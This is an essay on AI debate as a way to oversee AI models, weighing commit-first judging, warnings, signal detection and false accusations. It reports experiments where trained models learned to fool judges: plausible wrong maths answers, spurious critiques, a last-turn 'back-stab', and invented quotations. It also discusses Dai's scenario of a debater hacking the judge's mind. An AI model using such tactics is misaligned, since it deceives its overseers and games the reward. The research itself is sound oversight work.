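In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that how well opposing frames offset each other depends on their strength. They had people rate how persuasive various arguments were, then tested the arguments on other participants, using a similar question about a rally and another about limiting urban growth. When participants read equally strong opposing arguments, the effects roughly cancelled. When one argument was strong and the other weak, the strong one had more influence, even if participants saw the weak one more often. Sometimes the weak argument pushed people further towards the strong one's position. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but does not eliminate it.

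In these experiments, a strong frame is one that people find convincing, even if it is a poor guide to the answer. If Bob frames his wrong answer more convincingly than Alice frames her right one, her rival frame will not be enough to counter his, and repeating it will not help much. When the frames are equally strong, the judge falls back on their own principles. That is reasonable for a question about values, but on a factual question those principles may be no better a guide than Bob's frame.

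Neither pair of researchers tested frames that describe the same fact in different words, such as an operation's death rate and its survival rate. With such frames, the judge can at least check that the two descriptions are equivalent, though this doesn't settle which reaction to trust.

### Making the judge answer first

A warning relies on the judge to correct its judgement after something has influenced it. A developer can instead have the judge reach an answer before the influence can act. Zhou (2026) compared the two approaches with AI judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and found a very large difference.

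Zhou trained a small language model on school mathematics problems by rewarding it when a judge accepted its answers. The judge was a copy of the model and could not see the correct answers. The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. After training, the judge accepted 94% of its answers, though accuracy had not improved. The model had learned to make mistakes that looked right, and these also fooled other judges.

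On a sample of the problems, the trained model's judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers when it only scored them. Zhou then told the judge to solve each problem before scoring, and to reject the answer if uncertain. It still accepted 71.9%. Zhou next made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and counted the model's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer the whole time.

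The judge could already solve about 93% of these problems without seeing an answer. If it had worked independently when Zhou told it to recompute, it would have accepted a wrong answer only when it happened to make the same mistake, at most 7% of the time. It accepted them 71.9% of the time, so the answer it was shown was affecting its own calculation. Like the students who knew about anchoring, the judge was told to avoid the influence but couldn't separate it from its own work. Under the commit-first rule, a convincing presentation can change the verdict only if it changes the answer the judge writes down, and the judge wrote down the correct answer 97% of the time.

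#### When the judge has no answer of its own

The rule protects the judge only as well as the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this with 120 programming problems and 16 attempts at each, using unit tests to find out which programs worked. For each problem, the judge picked an attempt it liked. Zhou measured how much more often the judge accepted its chosen programs than those programs passed the tests. A large gap meant the judge was easy to fool. Committing first reduced the gap from 38 percentage points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

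This is a serious limitation because debate is meant to help a judge who cannot answer the question alone. If that judge commits to a wrong answer under a strict rule, Alice cannot change the verdict however good her argument is. In Irving, Christiano and Amodei's vacation example, a judge who committed to Bali and had to stick to it could not take the missing passport into account.

Commit-first fits better with recursive debate, in which the judge rules only on the last small claim. In the prime-counting example, the judge could work out whether the last number is prime before reading either debater's argument about it. The difficulty remains for claims that the debaters cannot reduce to a question the judge can answer, which include many of the claims where manipulation is most likely to matter.

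When there is no answer to commit to, a judge might commit to standards instead. Zhou suggests extending the method to open-ended work by having judges write a rubric (a list of marking criteria) or a test that a computer can run, but has not tried it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had AI judges compare pairs of answers to 650 questions and recorded how often a judge changed its preference when the answers appeared in the other order. Having the judges write their own rubrics reduced these reversals by 16.1% and contradictions within a judge's full set of rankings by 11.0%. These gains are modest, and they don't show that the judges became more accurate, because a judge can apply a bad rubric consistently.

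In the drug debate, the judge could write down what death rate would justify withdrawing the drug before hearing about the patient who died. Bob's story would then be less likely to change the standard, and the debaters would have to argue over the actual rate. This might work well against emotional appeals and misleading frames, but the judge may not know enough at the start to choose a sensible standard. Alice could reasonably argue for changing it after showing that untreated patients face a greater risk, but a rule that allowed her change would also give Bob a chance to influence the standard.

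People may also abandon an answer they have already given. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched 32.7% of the time. Committing first therefore protects people less if they can revise their answers freely, and Zhou's result depends partly on a matching rule that allowed no revision.

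### Influence without an argument

Some influences contain no claim that Alice could refute, replace or counter with a rival claim. Jalbert and colleagues list features that make a statement seem truer by making it easier to process, including the typeface, the contrast between text and background, the speaker's accent, the quality of a recording, and how easy the source's name is to pronounce. A judge may agree with Alice that Bob's recording is unusually clear and still find him more convincing because of it.

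AI judges have similar weaknesses. Zhou cites earlier work in which trivial additions to the text made strong AI judges accept wrong answers. In Zhou's own programming test, switching between a strict and a lenient instruction moved one judge from accepting 11 percentage points too few of the programs it favoured to accepting 72 points too many. A debater does not write the judge's instructions, but this sensitivity suggests that self-play could find phrases to use in the debate itself that sway the judge for no good reason.

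Alice might detect such a phrase, especially if she can read Bob's activations, and quote it to the judge. But the judge would still not know what the verdict would have been without it. An AI judge that obeyed an instruction to ignore the phrase might also still process it along with everything else.

Influence that survives being pointed out is the case where *d* is 0 in the model. Alice gains by exposing the tactic only if the penalty *b* exceeds the 0.2 she loses by making the accusation, and Bob is worse off for using it only if the penalty exceeds 1.7. The judge would have to rule against Bob while still finding him more convincing. If judges won't do that, Alice will learn in training to use the phrase herself instead of reporting it.

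A developer has other options that do not depend on the judge's self-control. Another system could rewrite both debaters' speeches in the same plain style before the judge reads them. This would remove many tricks of wording and presentation, but it might also lose distinctions that matter to the argument. The developer could also remove a suspicious feature from the debate and compare the verdicts of judges who read that version with those of judges who read the original. Alice could help by naming the feature to remove.

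## Judges who stop believing warnings

Alice may describe Bob's trick accurately and still fail, because the judge has already heard too many accusations. Warnings can also make people more suspicious in general, whether or not they help people tell a trick from a fair argument. The early warning about repetition made people doubt true statements as well as false ones, and the AI wardens sometimes put people off honest advice.

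### Better judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Psychologists developed it from studies of Second World War radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. In the theory's terms, a judge scores a hit by suspecting a manipulative speech and raises a false alarm by suspecting a fair one.

According to the theory, every speech arouses some suspicion. Manipulative speeches arouse more on average than honest ones, but the ranges overlap. The judge calls a speech manipulative when the suspicion it arouses passes a threshold. Discrimination is the judge's ability to tell the two kinds of speech apart. Response bias is the judge's readiness to call speeches manipulative, whether or not they are.

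Suppose a judge reads 100 manipulative speeches and 100 fair ones. The numbers below are invented.

| | Hits | False alarms | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50 | 20 | 72% |
| A warning that improves discrimination | 70 | 20 | 83% |
| A warning that only increases suspicion | 70 | 38 | 72% |

The last column gives the chance that a manipulative speech seems more suspicious to the judge than a fair one, if we pick one of each at random. A judge who cannot tell them apart scores 50%. (The figures assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of speech.)

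Both warnings help the judge catch 20 more tricks, so a researcher who tested them only on manipulative speeches could not tell them apart. Subtracting false alarms from hits is also unreliable, because the difference rises from 30 to 32 with the warning that only increases suspicion, even though the judge has learned nothing about manipulation.

### The dispute over inoculation games

This problem affects research on inoculation, some of which uses games. In the online game Bad News, players pose as producers of fake news and try to win followers with six techniques, such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. Several studies found that people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing.

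*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five papers on Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, this time counting the ratings of true headlines too. In one of the experiments, discrimination rose from 73% to 75% among Bad News players and from 70% to 71% among people who played Tetris instead. But the Bad News players also became more likely to call any headline unreliable. Across all the experiments, the games had no significant effect on discrimination compared with the control groups (0.08 standard deviations), but they made people clearly more sceptical of headlines in general (0.41).

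In the largest study, with 13,564 players, discrimination did improve slightly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of true headlines, which reported that Donald Trump wanted to build a border wall and that Britain would leave the European Union. Players had rated these 6.1 out of 7 before the game, and the game was unlikely to make them doubt such well-known facts. A developer who tested a warning only on obviously fair speeches would likewise miss that it makes judges distrust speeches whose fairness is less obvious.

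In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Graham, Skov and colleagues had four teams of students repeat one of the original experiments with more true posts. Playing the game lowered the 353 participants' belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51, and their ability to tell true posts from false ones did not change.

Supporters of inoculation have since replied with a reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. The psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes the method. If the experiments share a flaw, such as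 fake items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't remove it.

One earlier study of 1,002 people in India found a substantial improvement, but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, tested 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no improvement in participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

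The dispute is still open, and the answer may depend on the test items. Practice with feedback looks more promising than the games alone. In an experiment reported in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, people who did such exercises after playing became only slightly better at telling true from false (by 0.06 standard deviations), while people who only played did not improve. This suggests that developers who train judges on practice debates should include plenty of fair speeches and tell judges when they have wrongly suspected one.

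### General warnings and specific ones

An opponent in a debate can point at one particular statement, which the games cannot do. In *Real Solutions for Fake News*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) compared warnings about particular headlines with a general warning. They showed 2,561 Americans three true and six false political headlines. Some participants first read general advice on spotting misleading articles, modelled on a notice Facebook had used. Others saw tags on four of the false headlines, saying that fact-checkers either disputed them or had rated them false.

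On a four-point scale of accuracy, the general warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 and in true headlines by 0.12. A "Disputed" tag lowered belief in a false headline by 0.24 and cut the share of people who accepted it from 29% to 19%. A "Rated false" tag lowered belief by 0.34 and cut that share to 16%. Neither tag measurably reduced belief in the true headlines beside it. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*, warnings about misinformation also made factual news seem less credible, while fact-checks did not.

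So Alice does better to point out which of Bob's sentences is misleading than to remind the judge that debaters use tricks. But the tags in these experiments were always right and came from fact-checkers with no stake in the answer. Debaters will sometimes accuse each other wrongly, if only because a successful accusation helps them win.

### Wrong warnings and missing ones

A false warning can make people reject accurate information. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. In an online experiment, 434 American adults watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. Some then saw a notice that part of the article was inaccurate. Everyone then answered 20 questions about the video.

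People who read only a vague article answered 59% of the questions correctly. An accurate, detailed article raised the score to between 72% and 76%, depending on the set of questions, but adding the false notice after it lowered the score to between 68% and 70%. This drop was statistically significant for only one of the two sets. The notice also made the article seem less credible and raised the share of questions for which people chose "none of the answers are correct" from 7% to 15%.

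When the article did contain errors, the same notice helped only by a similar amount, raising scores on the affected questions from 46% to 52%, a gain that just missed statistical significance. Warned readers still did worse than people who had read the vague article. A false accusation against Alice could therefore weaken her argument about as much as a true one weakens Bob's. It would not cancel her argument, since people who wrongly distrusted the accurate article still did better than those who had never read it.

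Warnings can also mislead people about claims that carry no warning. Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire* describes an experiment in which David Rand and Gordon Pennycook asked 5,271 people to rate 12 true and 12 false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people found the unmarked false headlines more believable, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. Rand and Pennycook called this the implied truth effect. It was small, about 0.03 on the scale used by Clayton and colleagues, whose own experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

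In a debate, the judge may likewise take Alice's silence as a sign that Bob is arguing fairly. That is sensible if Alice usually catches manipulation, but it makes the tricks she misses more convincing. Since she and Bob run on the same network, she may consistently miss the same kinds of tricks.

### What an accusation is worth

Accusations of manipulation are less useful to the judge the more often debaters make them falsely. Suppose manipulation occurs in 30% of debates and the opponent flags it in 90% of those. Out of 1,000 debates, 300 contain manipulation and the opponent flags 270 of them. The table shows how likely a flag is to be correct at three rates of false accusation.

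| Share of clean debates flagged | True flags | False flags | Chance of manipulation if flagged | Chance of manipulation if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 270 | 35 | 89% | 4% |
| 50% | 270 | 350 | 44% | 8% |
| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, debaters flag clean debates as often as manipulated ones, so the chance of manipulation is 30% with or without a flag.

A flag from the opponent adds ln(*H*/*F*) to the judge's log-odds that manipulation has occurred, where *H* is the share of manipulated debates that get a flag and *F* is the share of clean debates that do. If *H* is 90%, a flag adds 2.9 when *F* is 5%, 0.6 when *F* is 50%, and nothing when *F* is 90%. Flagging more manipulation can't compensate for many false flags. Even if the opponent flagged every manipulated debate, a flag would add only 0.7 with *F* at 50%.

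The value of a flag also depends on how common manipulation is. If training worked well and only 2% of debates contained manipulation, a debater might flag 90% of those and 5% of clean debates, yet only 27% of its flags would be correct. The judge would have good reason to doubt most accusations, including the few true ones, where exposure would matter most. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried that honest debaters might forget how to point out lies, but the judge could also lose the habit of believing debaters who do.

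### The cry-wolf effect

Most research on whether people stop responding to warnings after false alarms concerns physical dangers. In laboratory experiments reported in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with something unpleasant, cancelled the threat, and then threatened them again. Cancelling a threat made the next one less frightening. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that people also act on warnings less over time when a hazard has a high rate of false alarms.

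Tornado warnings in the United States provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although their impressions of how often false alarms happened did not match the official record.

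Other work suggests that the effect is weaker than the fable implies. In a 2015 study, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program that sometimes predicted ice that never came. People were less willing to follow the advice when it included many false alarms, but lowering the false alarm rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their compliance and their decisions.

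A judge would therefore probably not dismiss all accusations after hearing a few false ones. LeClerc and Joslyn's result also suggests that Alice should say how confident she is that Bob is manipulating the judge, though this helps only if she has a reason to report it honestly.

The tornado studies are an imperfect guide to debate, because people can tell a tornado warning was false when no tornado comes, while a judge may never learn which accusations were false. The judge might therefore keep trusting false accusations or start to doubt true ones. If an AI judge has no memory of earlier debates, the developer would have to tell it how reliable accusations have been, or train it on debates where someone has established the truth.

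AI models may believe criticism too readily. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), one model criticised another's reasoning without knowing the correct answer. The researchers measured how often the second model abandoned a right answer (its "paranoia rate") and how often it corrected a wrong one. When the critic took an authoritative tone, GPT-3.5's paranoia rate rose by 14.8% and its accuracy did not improve. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it was revising its own answers, not judging a debate. Still, the experiment suggests that developers should measure how often an AI judge accepts false accusations and how often it rejects true ones, and test whether it responds to an accusation's tone or its content.

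### Who gains when the judge stops listening

A judge who ignores every accusation favours whoever manipulates better. In the log-odds model, the repair *d* and the penalty *b* both fall to zero, but accusing Bob still lowers Alice's log-odds of winning by *c*. With the earlier values (*e* = 1, *m* = 1.5, *c* = 0.2), Alice wins 38% of the time if she ignores Bob's trick and 33% if she exposes it. She will learn to keep quiet, and Bob can then use the trick without risk. Debate then protects the judge from manipulation no better than consultancy does.

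A judge who distrusts both debaters equally has little to go on except the opinion they started with. Suppose the judge leans towards Bob's wrong answer, so Alice's log-odds of winning start at -0.5, and her arguments add 1.5. She ends at 1 and wins 73% of the time. If distrust halves the effect of everything the debaters say, she ends at 0.25 and wins 56% of the time. If the judge disregards both debaters, she wins only 38% of the time, and Bob's chance of winning has risen by 35 percentage points even though he made no argument about the question.

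General distrust also weakens Bob's tricks. If he also uses a manipulative tactic worth 1.5, halving everything leaves Alice's chances unchanged at 38%, because her evidence loses as much force as his trick. Distrust helps Alice in this example only if it weakens Bob's tactic more than her evidence, which requires the judge to tell them apart.

If the judge already leans towards the right answer, distrusting both debaters does no harm, but the judge also has less need of a debate. Otherwise, the debater with the weaker case has a reason to persuade the judge that nobody is trustworthy. The judge would then be like a juror who thinks every expert says what they are paid to say. Creating this distrust may be easier than making people believe something false. The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, on research by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, reports that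 when bias leads people to misjudge information, it more often makes them doubt the truth than accept a falsehood.

### Accusations the judge can check

The arithmetic so far applies when the judge knows only that a debater made an accusation. If the debater supports the accusation with evidence, the judge can examine that evidence and does not have to trust the debater.

In the worst row of the table, debaters flag 90% of all debates, whether or not they contain manipulation. Suppose the judge checks each flag, and the check confirms 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. The judge would then confirm 243 of the 270 true flags and about 32 of the 630 false ones. A confirmed flag would be right 89% of the time, as reliable as a flag from debaters who rarely accuse wrongly. So a judge can learn a lot from two debaters who constantly accuse each other, provided that the checks are accurate.

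This is a good reply when the judge can see the evidence, as with a missing baseline or a quotation taken out of context. But a judge can confirm that Bob left something out and still be unsure whether it matters. For an accusation about tone or anchoring, the 5% and 90% in the example would be far too optimistic.

Checking also takes effort. A judge who has found nothing behind the last ten accusations may not check the eleventh, so the cry-wolf effect can return. The developer could have another system verify quotations and figures first and pass on only the accusations that hold up. The judge would then hear few false alarms, but would also hear no accusations about tricks the system cannot verify, and might conclude that Bob had used no such tricks.

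## False accusations and the regress they start

Checks help the judge tell true accusations from false ones, but Bob can still gain from a false one that the judge believes. In the log-odds model, he gives up manipulating the judge only if the penalty *b* exceeds (1 - *d*)*m* + *c*, where *c* is the log-odds a debater loses by spending words on an accusation. Unless the judge overcorrects, *b* must then be larger than *c*, so any penalty large enough to deter manipulation also lets Bob gain from a false accusation that the judge believes. With the values that deterred Bob earlier (*b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2), such an accusation adds 0.4 to his log-odds, which raises his chance of winning an even debate from 50% to 60%. If Alice has to spend as many words denying the accusation as he spent making it, he gains the full 0.6 and wins 65% of the time.

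### Accusing others of one's own misdeed

*Projection as an Interpersonal Influence Tactic* (Rucker and Pratkanis, 2001) reports four experiments with university students on the effects of accusing others of something the accuser has probably done. In all four, the accusation made the accuser look less guilty and the accused look guiltier.

In the first experiment, 58 students watched a video of three people playing a game. In each round, every player promised to cooperate and then voted in secret, and a player who broke the promise while the others kept it scored more than they did. Halfway through, the screen showed scores of 10, 2 and 2 without names, so the students could tell that somebody was lying, but not who. Half of the students also saw player B complain and ask which of the others was lying. The students then rated how competitive and dishonest each player had been, on a scale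 where 9 was the worst.

| Player | Rating without the accusation | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| B, the accuser | 5.34 | 3.97 |
| A | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| C | 5.18 | 5.56 |

Without the accusation, students suspected B the most. With it, they suspected him the least.

In the second experiment, 43 students watched the same game, and some first read a questionnaire suggesting that B badly wanted to win. Those students trusted B less, but accusing the others still lowered his rating, from 7.00 to 5.63. Rucker and Pratkanis found no sign that suspicion weakened the tactic. With only about ten students in each condition, though, they could have missed a moderate effect.

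The third experiment described a border war between two invented countries. When one country had accused the other of planning an attack, the 60 readers shifted some blame to the accused country. News reports that the accuser had started the fighting shifted blame back to the accuser, but the accusation worked about as well with the reports as without them. But the reports were only rumours, so the experiment doesn't show how well an accusation works against solid evidence.

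In the fourth experiment, 83 students read about Jack, who had taken home a stolen copy of a chemistry exam and then scored 93. When he accused no one, they rated the likelihood that he had cheated at 7.67 out of 9. The rating fell to 6.50 if he told the teacher that classmates might have cheated, and to 6.32 if he did so only after she had announced her suspicions. Suspicion also rose slightly towards classmates who had never had the stolen exam. Yet when asked, 77% of the students expected a cheat who accused someone else to look more suspicious. Rucker and Pratkanis think the tactic works partly because people expect it to backfire and so don't guard against it.

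The accusation did not clear Jack completely, since he still looked guiltier than the average student he had accused. Nobody in these experiments answered an accusation, whereas Alice can. UC Santa Cruz's *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001), a press release about the research, reports Pratkanis's advice to ask what an accuser stands to gain and to withhold judgement if the answers are unclear. A debate judge knows that both debaters gain from accusing each other, whether or not they are telling the truth, and cannot withhold judgement because the judge has to choose a winner.

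### A critic that learned to object to everything

AI debaters can learn to make groundless objections when training rewards such objections. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, to debate competition mathematics problems against itself. The proposer offered a solution and the critic responded to it. In a longer version of the debate, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was right. Training rewarded the proposer when the judge accepted the solution and the critic when the judge rejected it, whether or not the solution was correct.

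During training, the critic learned to attack even correct solutions harshly and emotively, for instance by insisting that they fell short of a complete proof. Wells and colleagues call these attacks spurious critiques. In the longer version, the critic also learned what they call the back-stab strategy. It accepted the solution in its opening critique, which left the proposer little to rebut, then declared it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

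In the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps of 512 debates each, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Wells and colleagues also tried Qwen3-30B itself as the judge. At the start it told right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, but it too began to reject correct ones, more slowly and less often.

The proposer's accuracy still rose. With the weaker judge, it ended up above that of a proposer trained without a critic and below that of one trained directly on the correct answers. Wells and colleagues explain that the proposer still does best by offering the best solution it can, even when the judge will probably reject it. Their training method also helps, because it compares each solution with seven others to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the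 judge used to accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and now accepts 30% and 5%. Correct solutions still score above average, so training still favours them, but their advantage is smaller and would vanish if the judge rejected everything.

A developer who wants only the proposer's answers might therefore tolerate a dishonest critic, but anyone who relies on the judge's verdict or wants a system that criticises honestly could not. The gain in accuracy is also less certain than the critic's behaviour, because Wells and colleagues reported one training run for each setup and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy.

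Wells and colleagues give two reasons for the spurious critiques. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, and nothing rewards it for honesty. It also has the last word in both versions. Since both faults lie in the rules of the game, they expect similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks. They suggest heavily penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make the game robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

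Kenton and colleagues, who ran a similar training experiment, think Wells and colleagues' problems were so easy for the model that it had little left to learn. They used harder problems and more capable models, and they capped the length of critiques, but their critics also learned to object. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws. These critics often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did, and they behaved just like critics told to attack.

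How much harm this did depended on the judge. When the judge could reason at length, the critic mostly pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, or quibbled over ambiguous wording, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Against this weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. The judge often believed the critic. When the proposer could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and reached better verdicts.

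In both experiments the critic objected to the solution, not to the proposer's tactics. A judge can in principle check such objections by rereading the problem and the solution. Accusations of manipulation are often harder to check, so false ones are probably harder to catch.

### Telling the judge to stop listening

A debater can also use an accusation to silence its opponent. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised this problem in a 2019 online exchange with the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen. Suppose Bob is about to lose. He tells the judge that Alice is hacking the judge's mind, and that anyone who keeps reading her messages will soon be under her control. The judge can't ask Alice to respond without taking that risk. If the judge asks Bob to explain, Bob can make up a story and hide a mind hack of his own in it.

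Cohen suggested that if Bob accuses Alice of hacking the judge's mind, the judge should stop reading Alice and flip coins to give Bob a 25% chance of winning. Bob would then have no reason to raise a false alarm unless his chances were already below 25%. Dai replied that this rule rewards a real attacker, because Alice would win 75% of the time even if Bob's accusation were true. The debate might then become a race to hack the judge first, or one side might attack and win at those odds despite being caught.

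No other percentage solves the problem. Suppose the accuser wins with probability *q* and the judge cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. A debater who would win with probability *p* by arguing honestly gains from a false alarm if *q* > *p*, and from a real attack, even one the opponent reports, if 1 - *q* > *p*. To deter both, *q* must be at least 1 - *p* and at most *p*, which is impossible when *p* is below one half. The table shows the options of a debater with *p* = 0.3.

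| Accuser's chance (*q*) | Wins with a false alarm | Wins with a reported attack | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | Attacking |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | A false alarm |

Unless a debate is exactly even, one debater has a less than even chance of winning by honest argument. If debate works as its supporters hope, that is usually the debater with the wrong answer, and the better debate works, the more that debater has to gain from a false alarm or an attack. If honest argument would give Bob only a 10% chance, then under Cohen's rule he can raise it to 25% with a false alarm or 75% with an attack.

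Deterrence is easier if the judge can sometimes recognise a true alarm. Suppose the accuser wins with probability *t* after a true alarm and *f* after a false one. Deterring both kinds of cheating then requires *t* to be at least 1 - *p* and *f* to be at most *p*, so the two must differ by at least 1 - 2*p*. The gap must be at least 40 percentage points for a debater with a 30% chance of winning, and at least 80 points for one with a 10% chance. A debater who is certain to lose can be deterred only by a judge who is never wrong about alarms.

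The developer could instead drop the zero-sum rule and let both debaters lose after an alarm. If each then had a 10% chance of being rewarded, a debater with more than a 10% chance of winning honestly would not benefit from raising an alarm, whether true or false. But, as with any rule that lets both sides lose, Alice would stay quiet about most tricks and report only those that left her with less than a 10% chance. Every alarm would also leave the debate without an answer.

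Cohen's main answer was that the judge should usually keep reading and make Bob explain what is wrong with Alice's statements. If Bob succeeds, Alice loses. This works only if exposing an attack is easier than carrying one out. Dai compared the danger to a flaw in networking software that lets an attacker take over a computer by sending it a message. If the judge had a weakness like that, no explanation from Bob could stop the attack while the judge kept reading Alice. Dai could not find an argument against this possibility in the original proposal for debate, and Cohen had little to add.

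### Accusations about accusations

If the judge does keep listening, the accusations themselves become a subject of debate. Bob says Alice is playing on the judge's fears. Alice says he is inventing this to discredit her, and Bob says her reply is another attempt to distract the judge. Krabbe (2002), in *Metadialogues*, calls a dialogue about another dialogue a metadialogue. One of his examples is a 2002 meeting of the International Whaling Commission, where countries that disagreed about whaling argued about whether to readmit Iceland as a full member, and then about whether to vote on that, which ended in shouting.

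Krabbe, a philosopher of argument, sees a danger of infinite regress here, because a discussion of the rules can always lead to a discussion of the rules for that discussion. He also wants everyone to have the right to challenge an improper move and protection from nit-picking and groundless charges. He proposes that whoever challenges a move must argue that it breaks the rules. If the challenge succeeds, the other side withdraws the move and pays the costs of the detour. If it fails, the move stands, and the challenger pays the costs and has to return to the original question. The same rules apply to challenges within the detour.

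Krabbe admits that this does not stop the regress. A participant who is about to lose one dispute can start another about how the first is being conducted, before the loss becomes apparent. His only advice to people who meet such an opponent is to abandon the dialogue, but a judge who did that would still have to decide who won.

Even precise charges can be hard to prove. In another paper, Krabbe notes that people accused of formal fallacies, which are errors in the logical structure of an argument, have many ways to escape the charge. For example, an argument is valid if it fits any valid pattern, so showing that it also fits an invalid one doesn't prove it invalid. Accusations of manipulation face a similar problem. If Bob shows that Alice's story about a patient fits the pattern of an emotional appeal, Alice can show that it also fits the pattern of relevant evidence.

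Aikin and Casey (2024), in *The Ambitious and the Modest Meta-Argumentation Theses*, point out that an accusation of fallacy is itself an argument about an argument, and that people can make errors there which they could not make otherwise. In 2020 Aikin named a related difficulty the owl of Minerva problem, after Hegel's remark that the owl of wisdom takes flight only at dusk. People learn to name an error only after seeing it often, and once they have the name, they can misuse it. They then need a name for the misuse, which they also learn only after seeing it often.

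False accusations complicate the idea of training judges to recognise common tricks. Debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, so if the judge has learned to distrust emotive language, debaters also learn that calling an opponent emotive wins votes. The developer can then train the judge to recognise false charges of emotiveness, but debaters will learn to wrongly accuse their opponents of making such false charges.

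The debaters also cannot argue about what should count as manipulation until they agree. Melchior (2024) argues that people can persuade each other by argument only if they already agree on which arguments are rational, and that they cannot reach this agreement by argument without an infinite regress. Krabbe gives an example from Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Socrates asks for shorter answers and Protagoras asks who is to decide the right length. They settle the dispute by bargaining. Socrates threatens to leave, and they agree to take turns asking questions, with the audience as umpire. In AI debate, the developer would have to set standards for such matters beforehand and give them to the judge.

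In practice, a turn limit ends the regress without settling who is right. The debater who speaks last can make an accusation that the opponent cannot answer. In the back-stab strategy, for example, the critic did not need to win an exchange of accusations if it could save its only attack for the final turn.

### Ways to stop it

A judge who can check the original charge can ignore the chain of accusations that follows. Suppose Bob says that Alice misquoted a study. Once the judge has compared the quotation with the study, Alice's claims about Bob's motives no longer matter. A simple program could easily stop some of the worst behaviour in Kenton and colleagues' experiment by checking whether the words a critic quotes appear in the proposer's solution.

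The judge also has to check the critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on programming problems and logic puzzles, using five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's verdicts. Those judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than in consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. They almost always worked through the problem themselves instead of taking the critic's word for it.

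In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that one of these judges had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in 31% in debate. It had treated the critic's opinion as testimony and summarised it. The critics in these two pairs were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how much each problem contributed. But a false accusation would fool a judge that stops checking when a critic speaks.

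Aikin and Casey describe a way to point out faulty reasoning that doesn't require the audience to trust the accuser. Most people accept the argument "all dogs are mammals and some mammals are pets, so some dogs are pets" because they agree with its conclusion. The mistake becomes obvious in the parallel argument "all triangles are polygons and some polygons are squares, so some triangles are squares." Alice could respond to manipulation in a similar way. If Bob argues against a drug by describing one patient it killed, she could describe one patient who died for lack of it. If his story was a good reason to withdraw the drug, hers would be an equally good reason to keep it. The judge can then see that neither story settles the question, without Alice having to call Bob manipulative.

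#### Charging for groundless accusations

Krabbe's cost rule and the proposal by Wells and colleagues both penalize false accusations. Rucker and Pratkanis mention a severe penalty from ancient Greece, where people who brought false charges in court could suffer the punishment that the accused would have faced.

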